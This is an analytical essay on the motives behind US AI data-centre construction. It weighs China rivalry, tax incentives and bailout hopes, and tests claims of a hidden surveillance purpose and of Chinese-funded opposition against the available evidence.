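Joe Biden and Donald Trump both treated data centres as a matter of national security. In January 2025, in his last week in office, Biden ordered federal agencies to offer land for AI data centres. A week later OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate, a $500 billion construction plan, at Trump's White House. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan, *Winning the Race*, and Trump signed an order to speed up permits for data centres. He also presented the 2026 permitting law as a way to compete with China, according to One News Page's *Trump signs energy and infrastructure permitting reform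 bill at Interior Department* (2026).

AI developers had encouraged the government to think in terms of rivalry with China. When the White House asked for ideas for its AI plan in early 2025, OpenAI replied that America's lead over China was narrow and shrinking. Anthropic proposed a national target of 50 GW of new power for AI by 2027. In October 2025, OpenAI asked the government to help add 100 GW of generating capacity a year, pointing out that China had added 429 GW in 2024 and the United States 51 GW.

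Some executives argue instead that America will win by selling its technology abroad. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely. Nvidia's chief executive similarly told senators in December 2026 that America "must win the global AI competition" and that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He added that America should get the best chips first, and more of them than any other country. Their argument supports exporting chips and building data centres in friendly countries as well as at home.

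In nearly all these documents, the companies were asking for something or defending themselves. Their statements show which arguments they expected to work in Washington, but provide almost no evidence of whether they worried about China. A company that wanted a grid connection would bring up China with officials either way.

Critics think the race with China is little more than a justification for building data centres. Mitch Jones of the campaign group Food & Water Watch says in *The AI Race With China Is a Lie Told by Big Tech* (Naked Capitalism, 2026) that talk of a race gives companies licence to override communities that object to data centres. He argues that the two countries have different goals, because American companies are pursuing AGI while China concentrates on robots and other products with built-in AI, which need less computing power. The AI Now Institute similarly accuses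 companies of using inflated demand forecasts to press governments for more power plants.

Jones is right that a Chinese robot maker doesn't need a 5 GW campus. But he acknowledges that Chinese companies also train large language models, and a country can gain an advantage over a rival that has different aims. His better objection is that China develops models almost as quickly without making AGI its main goal. If Chinese developers can stay close behind with far less compute, another American campus may add little to the American lead.

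Defenders answer that compute contributes directly to national power. The number of chips a country controls limits how many AI systems it can run at once to search for weaknesses in software, analyse intelligence or do scientific research. If AI comes to do most AI research, the country with more chips could also improve its models faster. Senator Tim Scott went further at the hearing where Huang testified, calling the race a matter of preserving American "sovereignty and dominance", as recorded in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. The weak point in the defenders' argument is that private companies own the chips and use many of them for adverts, office software and chatbots, so a larger total helps the government only if it can obtain some of that capacity or if the whole economy grows stronger.

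Even if this argument is correct, it may not explain why Google or Meta builds data centres, because national power benefits the country and a company can't charge the country for it.

### How much Chinese companies plan to spend

Chinese spending is large but well below American spending. The technology company Alibaba has promised at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, according to 虎嗅网's *AI进入“重工业时代”* (2026), a Chinese-language analysis. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was considering spending up to $70 billion in 2026 and might spend $100 billion in 2027.

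| Company | Planned capital spending |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta combined | $720–740 billion in 2026 |
| ByteDance | up to $70 billion in 2026 |
| Alibaba | at least $18 billion a year on average |

Together the two Chinese companies would spend about an eighth as much as the four American ones. Including Tencent, Huawei and China's state-owned telecoms companies would narrow the gap. Dollar spending is also an imperfect measure, since building is cheaper in China but American export controls make good chips harder to obtain there.

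Wanting only to out-build Chinese companies therefore can't explain the size of the American plans. A company that wanted America to have twice China's capacity could have stopped building long ago. To keep building because of China, it would have to believe that even a lead this large is unsafe, perhaps because China can add power plants so much faster.

### Timing, location and sales to China

Spending rose sharply before the policies that might have encouraged it. The old tax break began to shrink in 2023, but Alphabet's capital spending rose from about $32 billion that year to more than $52 billion in 2024. In February 2025, five months before the new tax law, Alphabet already planned to spend $75 billion that year. After Republicans won the November 2024 election, Alphabet's managers may have expected them to restore the tax break, but most of the 2024 spending came before the vote.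 Quartz reports that the Business Roundtable and the Chamber of Commerce, which represent companies of all kinds, campaigned hard for the change, so the lobbying wasn't specific to AI.

Similarly, construction of Stargate's first campus, in Abilene, Texas, began in 2024, months before the White House announcement. The later policies may have enlarged or accelerated such projects, but they didn't start them. Rivalry with China could still have been a motive, because Americans were worrying about Chinese AI well before 2025.

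The choice of sites is more informative. A company building chiefly for national security would give heavy weight to protection from attack and foreign interference, and would accept higher costs for it. Power, land and taxes seem to decide most locations instead. Virginia and Texas offer large exemptions, while California, Massachusetts and New York don't follow the federal rules on bonus depreciation in their own taxes, according to BDO's *4 Key OBBBA Provisions Data Centers Need to Know*. Electricity is also expensive in California and Massachusetts, so the effects of tax and power can't be separated by looking at locations alone. OpenAI is helping to develop a campus in the United Arab Emirates, which is hard to explain if the aim is to keep the most important computers safely at home. The campus fits Smith's version of the race better, and the American government supported it.

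Companies differ most over sales to China. Nvidia has repeatedly sought permission to sell advanced chips there, and in 2025 Trump agreed to this in return for a share of the revenue. At the December 2026 hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of putting national security at risk for profit. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang admitted smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had complied with export controls. Anthropic, by contrast, supports strict export controls and refuses to serve Chinese-controlled companies.

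Nvidia and Anthropic both hold positions that serve their commercial interests. Nvidia earns money from each extra buyer, while Anthropic benefits when its Chinese competitors have fewer chips. Anthropic gave up some revenue by turning away Chinese-owned customers, which makes its concern more believable than words alone would. But Nvidia mainly supplies data centres, so its behaviour is weak evidence of the motives of the companies that order them.

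### Whether companies are counting on a rescue

Some critics suspect that AI companies are making themselves too big to fail, so that a government would have to rescue them to protect the economy. The suspicion grew on 5 November 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, spoke at a Wall Street Journal conference. Tangermann reports in *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry* that she suggested the government might "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". According to Storyboard18, she explained that a federal guarantee could lower the company's interest rates and let it borrow more against the same amount of its own money.

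Guarantees lower the interest rate on debt, as Broadcom's guarantee of Anthropic's chip debt showed. The difference in that case was 2.75 percentage points, which would save $275 million a year on $10 billion of debt. If the government gave the guarantee, taxpayers would carry the risk.

Friar withdrew the remark the same day, writing that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments" (Quartz, *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*). She explained that she had meant the private sector and government both had to play their part in building industrial capacity (Wheeler, 2025, *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*). The next day David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, ruled out any federal bailout. He wrote that America had at least five frontier developers and that if one failed, others would replace it (Dataconomy,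 2025, *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal*). Unnamed officials then said that a backstop was not on the table (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*).

Sam Altman also wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. But Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* points out that the company had recently asked the government to extend manufacturing incentives to AI data centres and their equipment, so it evidently wanted public money in the form of tax credits. Friar's unscripted remark is better evidence of what OpenAI's managers had discussed than a correction written during a public row.

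Senator Warren continued her criticism in January 2026, accusing OpenAI of "privatizing profits" while looking for ways to make the public share its losses (Senator Warren's office, 2026). By November 2026 some critics thought a rescue had already begun. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) use the law professor Cheryl Block's idea of a covert bailout, in which a government supports an industry through looser rules or tax relief instead of cash. They count the permitting law as an example, though they acknowledge that it contains no explicit promise to rescue anyone. They also note that in August the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, signalled that it would exempt some data centre debt from important rules, which would make that debt easier to package and sell.

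The exemption matters because it could spread losses to more investors, and a government is more likely to step in when many people stand to lose. But a definition of "bailout" that covers the permitting law would also cover almost any helpful policy. That law also helps solar farms and gas pipelines, and the hyperscalers were not in distress when Congress passed it.

Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, doubts that any technology company is too big to fail, because failure is normal in Silicon Valley. Earlier start-up failures are a less reassuring precedent now that banks, insurers and bondholders have lent so much for data centres.

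Managers who hope for government help have a slightly stronger reason to build. In the earlier campus example, suppose they see a 10 per cent chance that the government would cover half the $30 billion loss on a surplus campus. Their expected loss on a surplus campus falls to $28.5 billion, and building is justified if the chance of needing the campus is at least 8.7 per cent, down from 9.1 per cent. Such a small change would rarely alter the decision. A near-certain rescue would matter more, since it would roughly halve the threshold.

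Building in order to be rescued makes much less sense as a plan, because executives would have to risk their own shares and jobs for a rescue that the government has publicly ruled out and that might save only their creditors. Friar instead described government support coming first and letting OpenAI build more. Evidence that a company was building in order to be rescued might include a memo recommending extra debt because it would make a rescue harder to refuse, or the company paying more to spread its loans among banks and pension funds for no other benefit, but no such evidence has come out.

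## Claims that the data centres have a hidden purpose

Some opponents of the data centres believe that the companies have a purpose they could never admit to, and that their stated reasons, serving customers and building better models, are a cover story. This differs from motives such as wanting a tax break or fearing a rival, which a company could admit to without much embarrassment.

### What people claim, and where

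The most detailed version comes from Tom DeWeese, a property rights campaigner who has warned for decades about United Nations plans for sustainable development. *The AI Prison Planet* (DeWeese, 2026), a cover story in the conservative magazine The New American, argues that AI gives "globalists" the "total surveillance" they need to control people. DeWeese expects digital identity systems to decide who can bank, travel or see a doctor. His article *We Must Stop the Growing AI Threat to Our Freedom* adds that the data centres will hold the "huge databanks" needed to enforce this control. The summary of a third article, *Are AI and its Massive Data Centers the Answer* (DeWeese, 2026), calls gathering data on every American "the reason" for the buildings.

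Similar claims circulate in newsletters and on social media. On Substack, Cain calls the sites "AI Surveillance Centers" that will store camera footage and a record of every payment in a cashless society. Another Substack writer, dylaneleven, published the transcript of a Facebook video linking the data centres to "15-min cities", a planning idea that some people see as a scheme to confine residents to their own districts. The speaker cites an AI chatbot as the source, but a chatbot has no access to secret plans and often goes along with whatever a question assumes, so its answer isn't evidence for the claim.

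In Facebook groups that oppose data centres, Goldman found posts calling them "military bases", "killing machines" and tools for "population control". Other posts accused officials of choosing farmland so that local people could no longer grow food. CEDMO's *Data center backlash sparks misinformation on animal deaths* examines an internet personality's claim on TikTok that data centres were "making calves lifeless". Some claims reach much larger audiences. The Russian state broadcaster RT has promoted clips in which the American commentator Tucker Carlson says data centres are aimed at "micromanaging population", according to Alethea's *How state actors and AI slop are amplifying data center revolt*.

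No major national poll has asked how many people believe these claims. Polls about opposition to data centres give only indirect evidence. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found that 71 per cent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area in March 2026. When Gallup later asked opponents to explain why in their own words, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, about a fifth mentioned quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs. Most of the remaining answers concerned AI itself, so some people may have mentioned surveillance, but too few for Gallup to report it separately. In the University of Virginia National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), a survey of 3,200 adults, opponents most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment".

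These answers may understate the fear of surveillance. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* found that Americans expected AI to do more harm to privacy and data security than to any of 12 other things it asked about. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes an experiment that compared data centres with warehouses, landfills and nuclear power plants. People seemed to judge the other facilities on their own merits, but they judged data centres partly by their opinion of the AI industry. Someone who distrusts the industry over privacy might therefore oppose a data centre but give water as the reason when polled.

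### What governments want from AI surveillance

American agencies have used technology companies' computers for surveillance before. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA was obtaining emails, chats and files from Google, Microsoft, Facebook and other companies through a programme called PRISM. A year earlier, that claim would have sounded much like current posts claiming that data centres have a hidden purpose.

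AI makes such material more useful, because software can search recordings that no agency has enough staff to review. *US government ramps up mass surveillance with help of AI tech* reports a surge in the Department of Homeland Security's contracts with private companies for automated surveillance in airports, adapters that turn agents' phones into biometric scanners, and a system that uses emergency-call data to predict where incidents will happen.

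Some of the companies building data centres want this business. At a meeting in 2024, Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, predicted that AI would monitor networks of cameras and that "citizens will be on their best behavior". DeWeese quotes the remark accurately, but the religious blog Prophecy Update (2026) wrongly reports that Ellison gave mass surveillance as the "real purpose" of the data centres. He was describing something customers could do with Oracle's technology. His remark is good evidence that Oracle would like to sell surveillance systems, but the largest known customer for its new capacity is OpenAI.

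The clearest evidence of what the government wants is its dispute with Anthropic. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, directed that all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use", according to Lawfare. Anthropic was already supplying the military, but its contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In a public statement, Anthropic supported the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence but refused to drop either restriction. Dario Amodei argued that the government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

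The Pentagon replied that it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance was illegal, DW reported. Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the government still rejected any restrictions. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies from hostile countries. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that a government lawyer later told judges Anthropic was in effect demanding "an operational veto" over lawful uses of its AI.

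The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

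The Pentagon's refusal to accept the ban suggests that it wanted to keep some options open, since the ban would have barely restricted it if it had no interest in mass surveillance. It could, however, have objected to a supplier setting rules for it without planning to break them. Its assurance is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Amodei's example shows, an official who thinks of mass surveillance as illegal wiretapping might not count the analysis of purchased records.

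The dispute is also evidence against a secret agreement to build the data centres for surveillance. If the government and the industry had agreed to this, it would be odd for Anthropic, one of the main tenants, to refuse in public and be punished for it. Other developers have been more accommodating. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, though Sam Altman said the agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance.

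### How much computing surveillance needs

DeWeese's "databanks" would need storage, and storage takes far less power than AI does. The NSA's Utah Data Center, finished around the time of Snowden's leaks, has a power supply of 65 MW. A 1 GW campus has enough power for 15 such centres, and the 36 GW under construction in America in March 2026 would be enough for more than 500. In 2013 Forbes published outside experts' estimates, based on the building's plans, that the Utah centre could store 3 to 12 exabytes. An exabyte is a million terabytes, and a large hard drive in 2026 holds about 30 terabytes and draws about 10 watts. Storing 12 exabytes would therefore take about 400,000 drives, and the drives would draw about 4 MW in total.

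The power that a national surveillance archive would need can be estimated from some rough assumptions. Suppose 340 million Americans each have a 10-megabyte identity file, enough for photographs and fingerprints, and spend an hour a day on the phone. Compressed speech takes up about a kilobyte a second. Suppose also that 100 million cameras record all day at one megabit a second.

| What the archive holds | Exabytes | Power for the hard drives |
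|---|---|---|
| Identity files for every American | 0.0034 | 1 kilowatt |
| All phone calls for a year | 0.45 | 150 kilowatts |
| The highest estimate for the Utah centre | 12 | 4 MW |
| All video from 100 million cameras for a year | 394 | 130 MW |

Storing a year of the whole country's phone calls would therefore take about as much power as one of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. Servers, cooling and spare copies might triple the figures, which would bring the video archive to about 400 MW, or roughly 1 per cent of the capacity under construction. An agency that wanted such an archive would buy hard drives, but the companies are instead buying AI chips, which are a very expensive way to store data.

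A digital identity system needs even less. All the files in this example would fit on about 110 drives. India's Aadhaar system had enrolled more than a billion people, with fingerprints and iris scans, by 2016, years before anyone built a gigawatt data-centre campus.

A believer can make the better argument that the chips are for analysing the recordings. If one GPU could process 100 camera feeds at once, 100 million cameras would need a million GPUs, which would draw about 2.4 GW, a fifteenth of the capacity under construction. The requirement could be much lower, since software can skip footage of an empty car park, or higher if the agency used a more capable model. A few of the new campuses could therefore in principle be used to monitor every camera in the country, which is a good reason to want legal limits on their use but doesn't explain the rest of the construction.

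### Who pays for the capacity

A secret customer would also have to pay for the data centres. The US government's published total for intelligence spending, including satellites and salaries, was about $106 billion in 2024. Together, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to invest about seven times as much in 2026. The largest publicly known deal of this kind is a cloud computing contract that the NSA awarded to Amazon in 2021. It is worth up to $10 billion over several years, which is as much as Amazon expects to invest every 17 days in 2026.

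Known customers account for much of the demand for data centres. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made up about half of the cloud companies' backlog in May 2026, and that Anthropic alone is paying SpaceX $15 billion a year. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from outside businesses and subscribers. If the cloud companies were doing secret work for free, it would occupy expensive chips without bringing in revenue, and Google Cloud's profit margin would probably have fallen instead of doubling since early 2025.

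PRISM suggests that an agency would have little reason to pay for data centres. A leaked slide put the programme's cost at about $20 million a year, which was low because the companies had already collected the data and paid for the computers. An agency that wants information about Americans can still get it from companies, by legal order or by purchase, without influencing what they build.

Meta and Google record on a vast scale what users read, click on and search for, and they use AI chips to decide which adverts to show them. Critics call this "surveillance capitalism", and it is one of Meta's reasons for buying chips. People may dislike this purpose, but Meta does not hide it, since it describes its advertising business in every annual report.

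The stronger claim would be much more believable if someone found a contract reserving most of a campus for an intelligence agency, or a large stream of revenue in a cloud company's accounts that no known customer could explain. The same would be true if engineers noticed equipment copying data from phone networks into a site, as Mark Klein did at AT&T. Thousands of people sell the capacity, assign work to the machines and check the accounts, and none of them has reported anything like this.

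### Military use, population control and farmland

The military claim also contains some truth. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total through 2028, and Anthropic's dispute began because the military was using its model. So some of the machines do military work. But a campus built mainly for the armed forces would look different, because the Pentagon's rules for classified computing require shielded rooms, controlled entry and staff with security clearances. Building plans that applied those rules to most of a site would be strong evidence of a mainly military purpose, and so would a military lease covering most of its capacity.

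"Population control" can mean directing how people behave or reducing their number. In the first sense, the claim adds little to the surveillance claim except an intention to control people. In the second, nobody has explained how the computers would kill anyone. Gas turbines at data centres do pollute the air, and people nearby have reason to worry about their health. But the owners burn gas because they can't get enough electricity from the grid, and the pollution brings them lawsuits and delays. Evidence for the claim would be a plan to cause deaths, or at least a company choosing a more dangerous power source when a cleaner one was just as cheap and quick to install.

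The data centres planned or under construction in America would take far too little farmland to cause the food shortage DeWeese predicts. He cites an estimate that data centres will need another 40,000 acres worldwide over five years, and a report that America loses 2,000 acres of farmland every day to all other uses. At that rate, America loses 40,000 acres in 20 days. The estimate looks too low, because a single project in Utah, Stratos, planned to occupy that much. CEDMO cites a Pew Research Center analysis that found about 1,500 American sites planned or under construction, while Axios reported some 3,000. If every site took 224 acres of farmland, the average size DeWeese gives, they would use about 336,000 acres on the lower count and 670,000 on the higher. Even the higher figure is less than a tenth of 1 per cent of American farmland.

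Developers have an ordinary reason to choose farms, which are flat, cheap and often close to high-voltage lines. The claim would be more plausible if they regularly paid extra for fertile soil when poorer land nearby had the same power supply, or bought farms and left them empty.

### Bills, water and land

Practical complaints about data centres have much better evidence behind them than these theories do, though people who reject the theories sometimes dismiss both. Data centres have added to electricity demand in regions where supply is short, which raises prices for everyone on the same grid. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, stands on 1,200 acres that were cornfields about two years earlier. A family that farmed there has lost the use of that land, even though the national food supply has hardly changed.

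Water complaints vary more by site. Some cooling systems evaporate millions of gallons a day, while others circulate the same water and need little more once they are full. Clark and colleagues think early reporting may have exaggerated the problem. In their survey of 2,187 people, more than 45 per cent named electricity as their biggest environmental concern about data centres, and 27 per cent named water. The survey listed only environmental concerns, so it can't show how many people were more worried about surveillance.

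These complaints could all be true even if the data centres have no hidden purpose. DeWeese reports, for instance, that a utility near New Carlisle raised its rates, and elsewhere claims that "tech tyrants" plan to leave residents without power. The bills are evidence of the rate increase, though other costs may also have contributed to it. They aren't evidence of a plan to cut off power, because a company that simply wanted a lot of electricity would have the same effect on prices.

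### How secrecy costs developers trust

The companies' secrecy about other matters has made claims of a hidden purpose easier to believe. The sociologist Eric Bonds and his colleague Viktor Newby found in 2025 that 25 of 31 Virginia localities with data centres had signed non-disclosure agreements. These agreements can stop officials from naming the company, or from saying how much water or power it wants, until the project is nearly settled. Developers also buy land and apply for permits through companies with unfamiliar names. Meta, for example, planned Hyperion in Louisiana through a subsidiary called Laidley LLC.

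Secrecy has commercial benefits while a developer is assembling a site. Suppose Meta needs 1,000 acres at $10,000 an acre. If the owners learned who the buyer was and demanded ten times as much, the land would cost an extra $90 million, about 0.2 per cent of the price of a 1 GW campus. At $1 million an acre, below some of the offers DeWeese describes, it would cost nearly $1 billion more than at the original price. A developer may also want secrecy to stop rivals from learning where spare grid capacity is, or to negotiate with several counties at once.

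Most of these reasons for secrecy no longer apply once the developer owns the land and has its power contract. Secrecy after that needs another justification, and sometimes there isn't a good one. In 2021, the city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to stop a newspaper from learning how much water Google's data centres used, arguing that the figure was a trade secret. The city gave up a year later, and the records showed that Google was using more than a quarter of the city's water. The water was for ordinary cooling, but residents had seen their own officials fight to withhold the figure from them.

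In Saline Township, a farming community outside Ann Arbor, Michigan, a vote against a data centre also failed to stop it. The developer Related Digital wanted to build the centre for Oracle and OpenAI, at a cost of $16 billion according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Not in my backyard*. The township board voted against the project in September 2025. Related Digital sued, and the township settled within weeks. Goldman reports that construction began less than two months after the vote. OpenAI announced its part in the project only at the end of October, after the settlement.

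The public record shows legal and financial pressures that explain Saline's settlement more simply than an order from somebody powerful would. Michigan law limits a township's power to exclude a type of land use, and the developer argued that Saline had done so. The small township faced years of legal fees and might still have lost, whereas the settlement gave it money for its fire services and farmland, along with limits on noise and water use. Everyone involved acted within the law and mostly in open court. For the project's opponents, though, the outcome was the same as if the vote had never taken place, and a resident could easily conclude that such an order had been given. Secrecy then continued at the state level, where Michigan's attorney general complained that the utility had blacked out large parts of its electricity contracts for the site.

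Police monitoring of data centre opponents has added to the distrust. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that activists see the monitoring as intimidation, and that it is feeding fears of wider surveillance by AI. It quotes Karen Feridun, a Pennsylvania activist, who says police also spied on her campaign against fracking in the 2010s. The monitoring is little evidence of why companies build data centres, because police would watch a protest movement whatever the data centres were for. But it does mean that the people who spread the claim have already been surveilled.

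*Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, notes that many Americans are still unsure about data centres or unfamiliar with them. A resident who can't find out who owns a site, what it will do or why the board changed its mind may accept the first complete explanation somebody offers. Developers probably lose more than they gain by staying silent. Clark and colleagues counted at least 88 projects cancelled since 2021 and more than 50 counties with bans, most of them temporary.

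### The claim that China is behind the opposition

Some supporters of the data centres make a similar claim about the opponents, that they secretly work for China. *The theory taking the rich by storm* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, blamed "foreign-sourced dark money" for the opposition in May 2026. President Trump has also said that China is behind the anger. *Trump says China is driving anger at US data centres* (The Star, 2026) reports that people living near a Virginia site blamed noise, fumes and gas turbines instead.

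The most specific accusation came from Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor and television personality who is leading the Stratos project in Utah. After protests in May, he said his staff had traced internet addresses and found "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese government. He named a charity, Alliance for a Better Utah, and a political consultancy, Elevate Strategies, along with several current and former employees. Both organisations denied it. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) reports that O'Leary called his evidence "irrefutable" but later said he had "no evidence". He now faces a defamation lawsuit.

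Brumfiel checked the charity's tax records and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. This evidence is limited because the records end well before the 2026 protests. O'Leary's retraction is much stronger evidence, because he had financial and legal interests in being right.

As with surveillance, part of the claim is true. In June OpenAI said it had banned an undisclosed number of ChatGPT accounts that a private Chinese company probably ran for provincial government clients. The operators posed as Americans and published comments and images about electricity demand and rising bills. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations of such campaigns, said the debate "existed already" and that he saw no sign the operation had succeeded. His statement deserves some weight because OpenAI builds data centres and would benefit if the public believed that foreigners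 had invented the opposition.

The social network X announced in late August that it had found a Chinese network of about 200,000 fake accounts. X said that only 200 of them had posted about AI and energy in a way that could manipulate the debate, according to the statement reproduced in Alabama Daily News (2026). The total can therefore give a false impression of the size of the campaign against data centres.

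Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, looked for the 200 accounts by searching for an obscure hashtag that appeared in X's screenshots. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that he found 90 posts, all from January, and identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement. The article's summary says that "most" of the accounts had none, but 59 is less than a third of 200, and a search for one hashtag could have missed the rest. Linvill concluded that "no real humans" had seen the posts. His conclusion is well supported for the accounts he found, and nobody has published evidence that the others got more engagement.

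Foreign state media have been more visible. Alethea, a company that tracks online threats, counted about 700 mentions of data centres in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media in the first half of 2026, or about four a day. It also found a Russian operation inventing stories about particular sites. But Alethea told Richards that it had not tried to measure whether this changed anyone's mind, and Richards found that most of the material repeated accurate reporting by American journalists. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* reports that industry groups also admit they can't say how many hostile posts come from China. One of their examples is "Indiana Life", a Facebook page with 44,000 followers that is based in Bangladesh. 404 Media's *AI grifters are making anti data center slop with AI* describes hundreds of similar pages as spam that exploits whatever Americans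 are already worried about.

China would have good reason to encourage an argument that slows American AI, whether or not it started that argument, so Chinese posts about data centres are almost equally likely under both explanations. The timing of the posts is more informative. Every post that Linvill found dates from January, yet the Annenberg Public Policy Center measured a 12-point rise in opposition in the months after its February and March survey. Opponents also turn up in person. *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S.* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they made about 90 per cent of the public comments in a study of hundreds of local government meetings.

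Jason Smith, who chairs the House Ways and Means Committee, has accused American non-profits of taking money from China and stirring up opposition to data centres. Bank records showing Chinese money reaching local organisers would support the accusation. The dates of any payments would also matter, because a group that was already campaigning before the money arrived would probably have campaigned without it.
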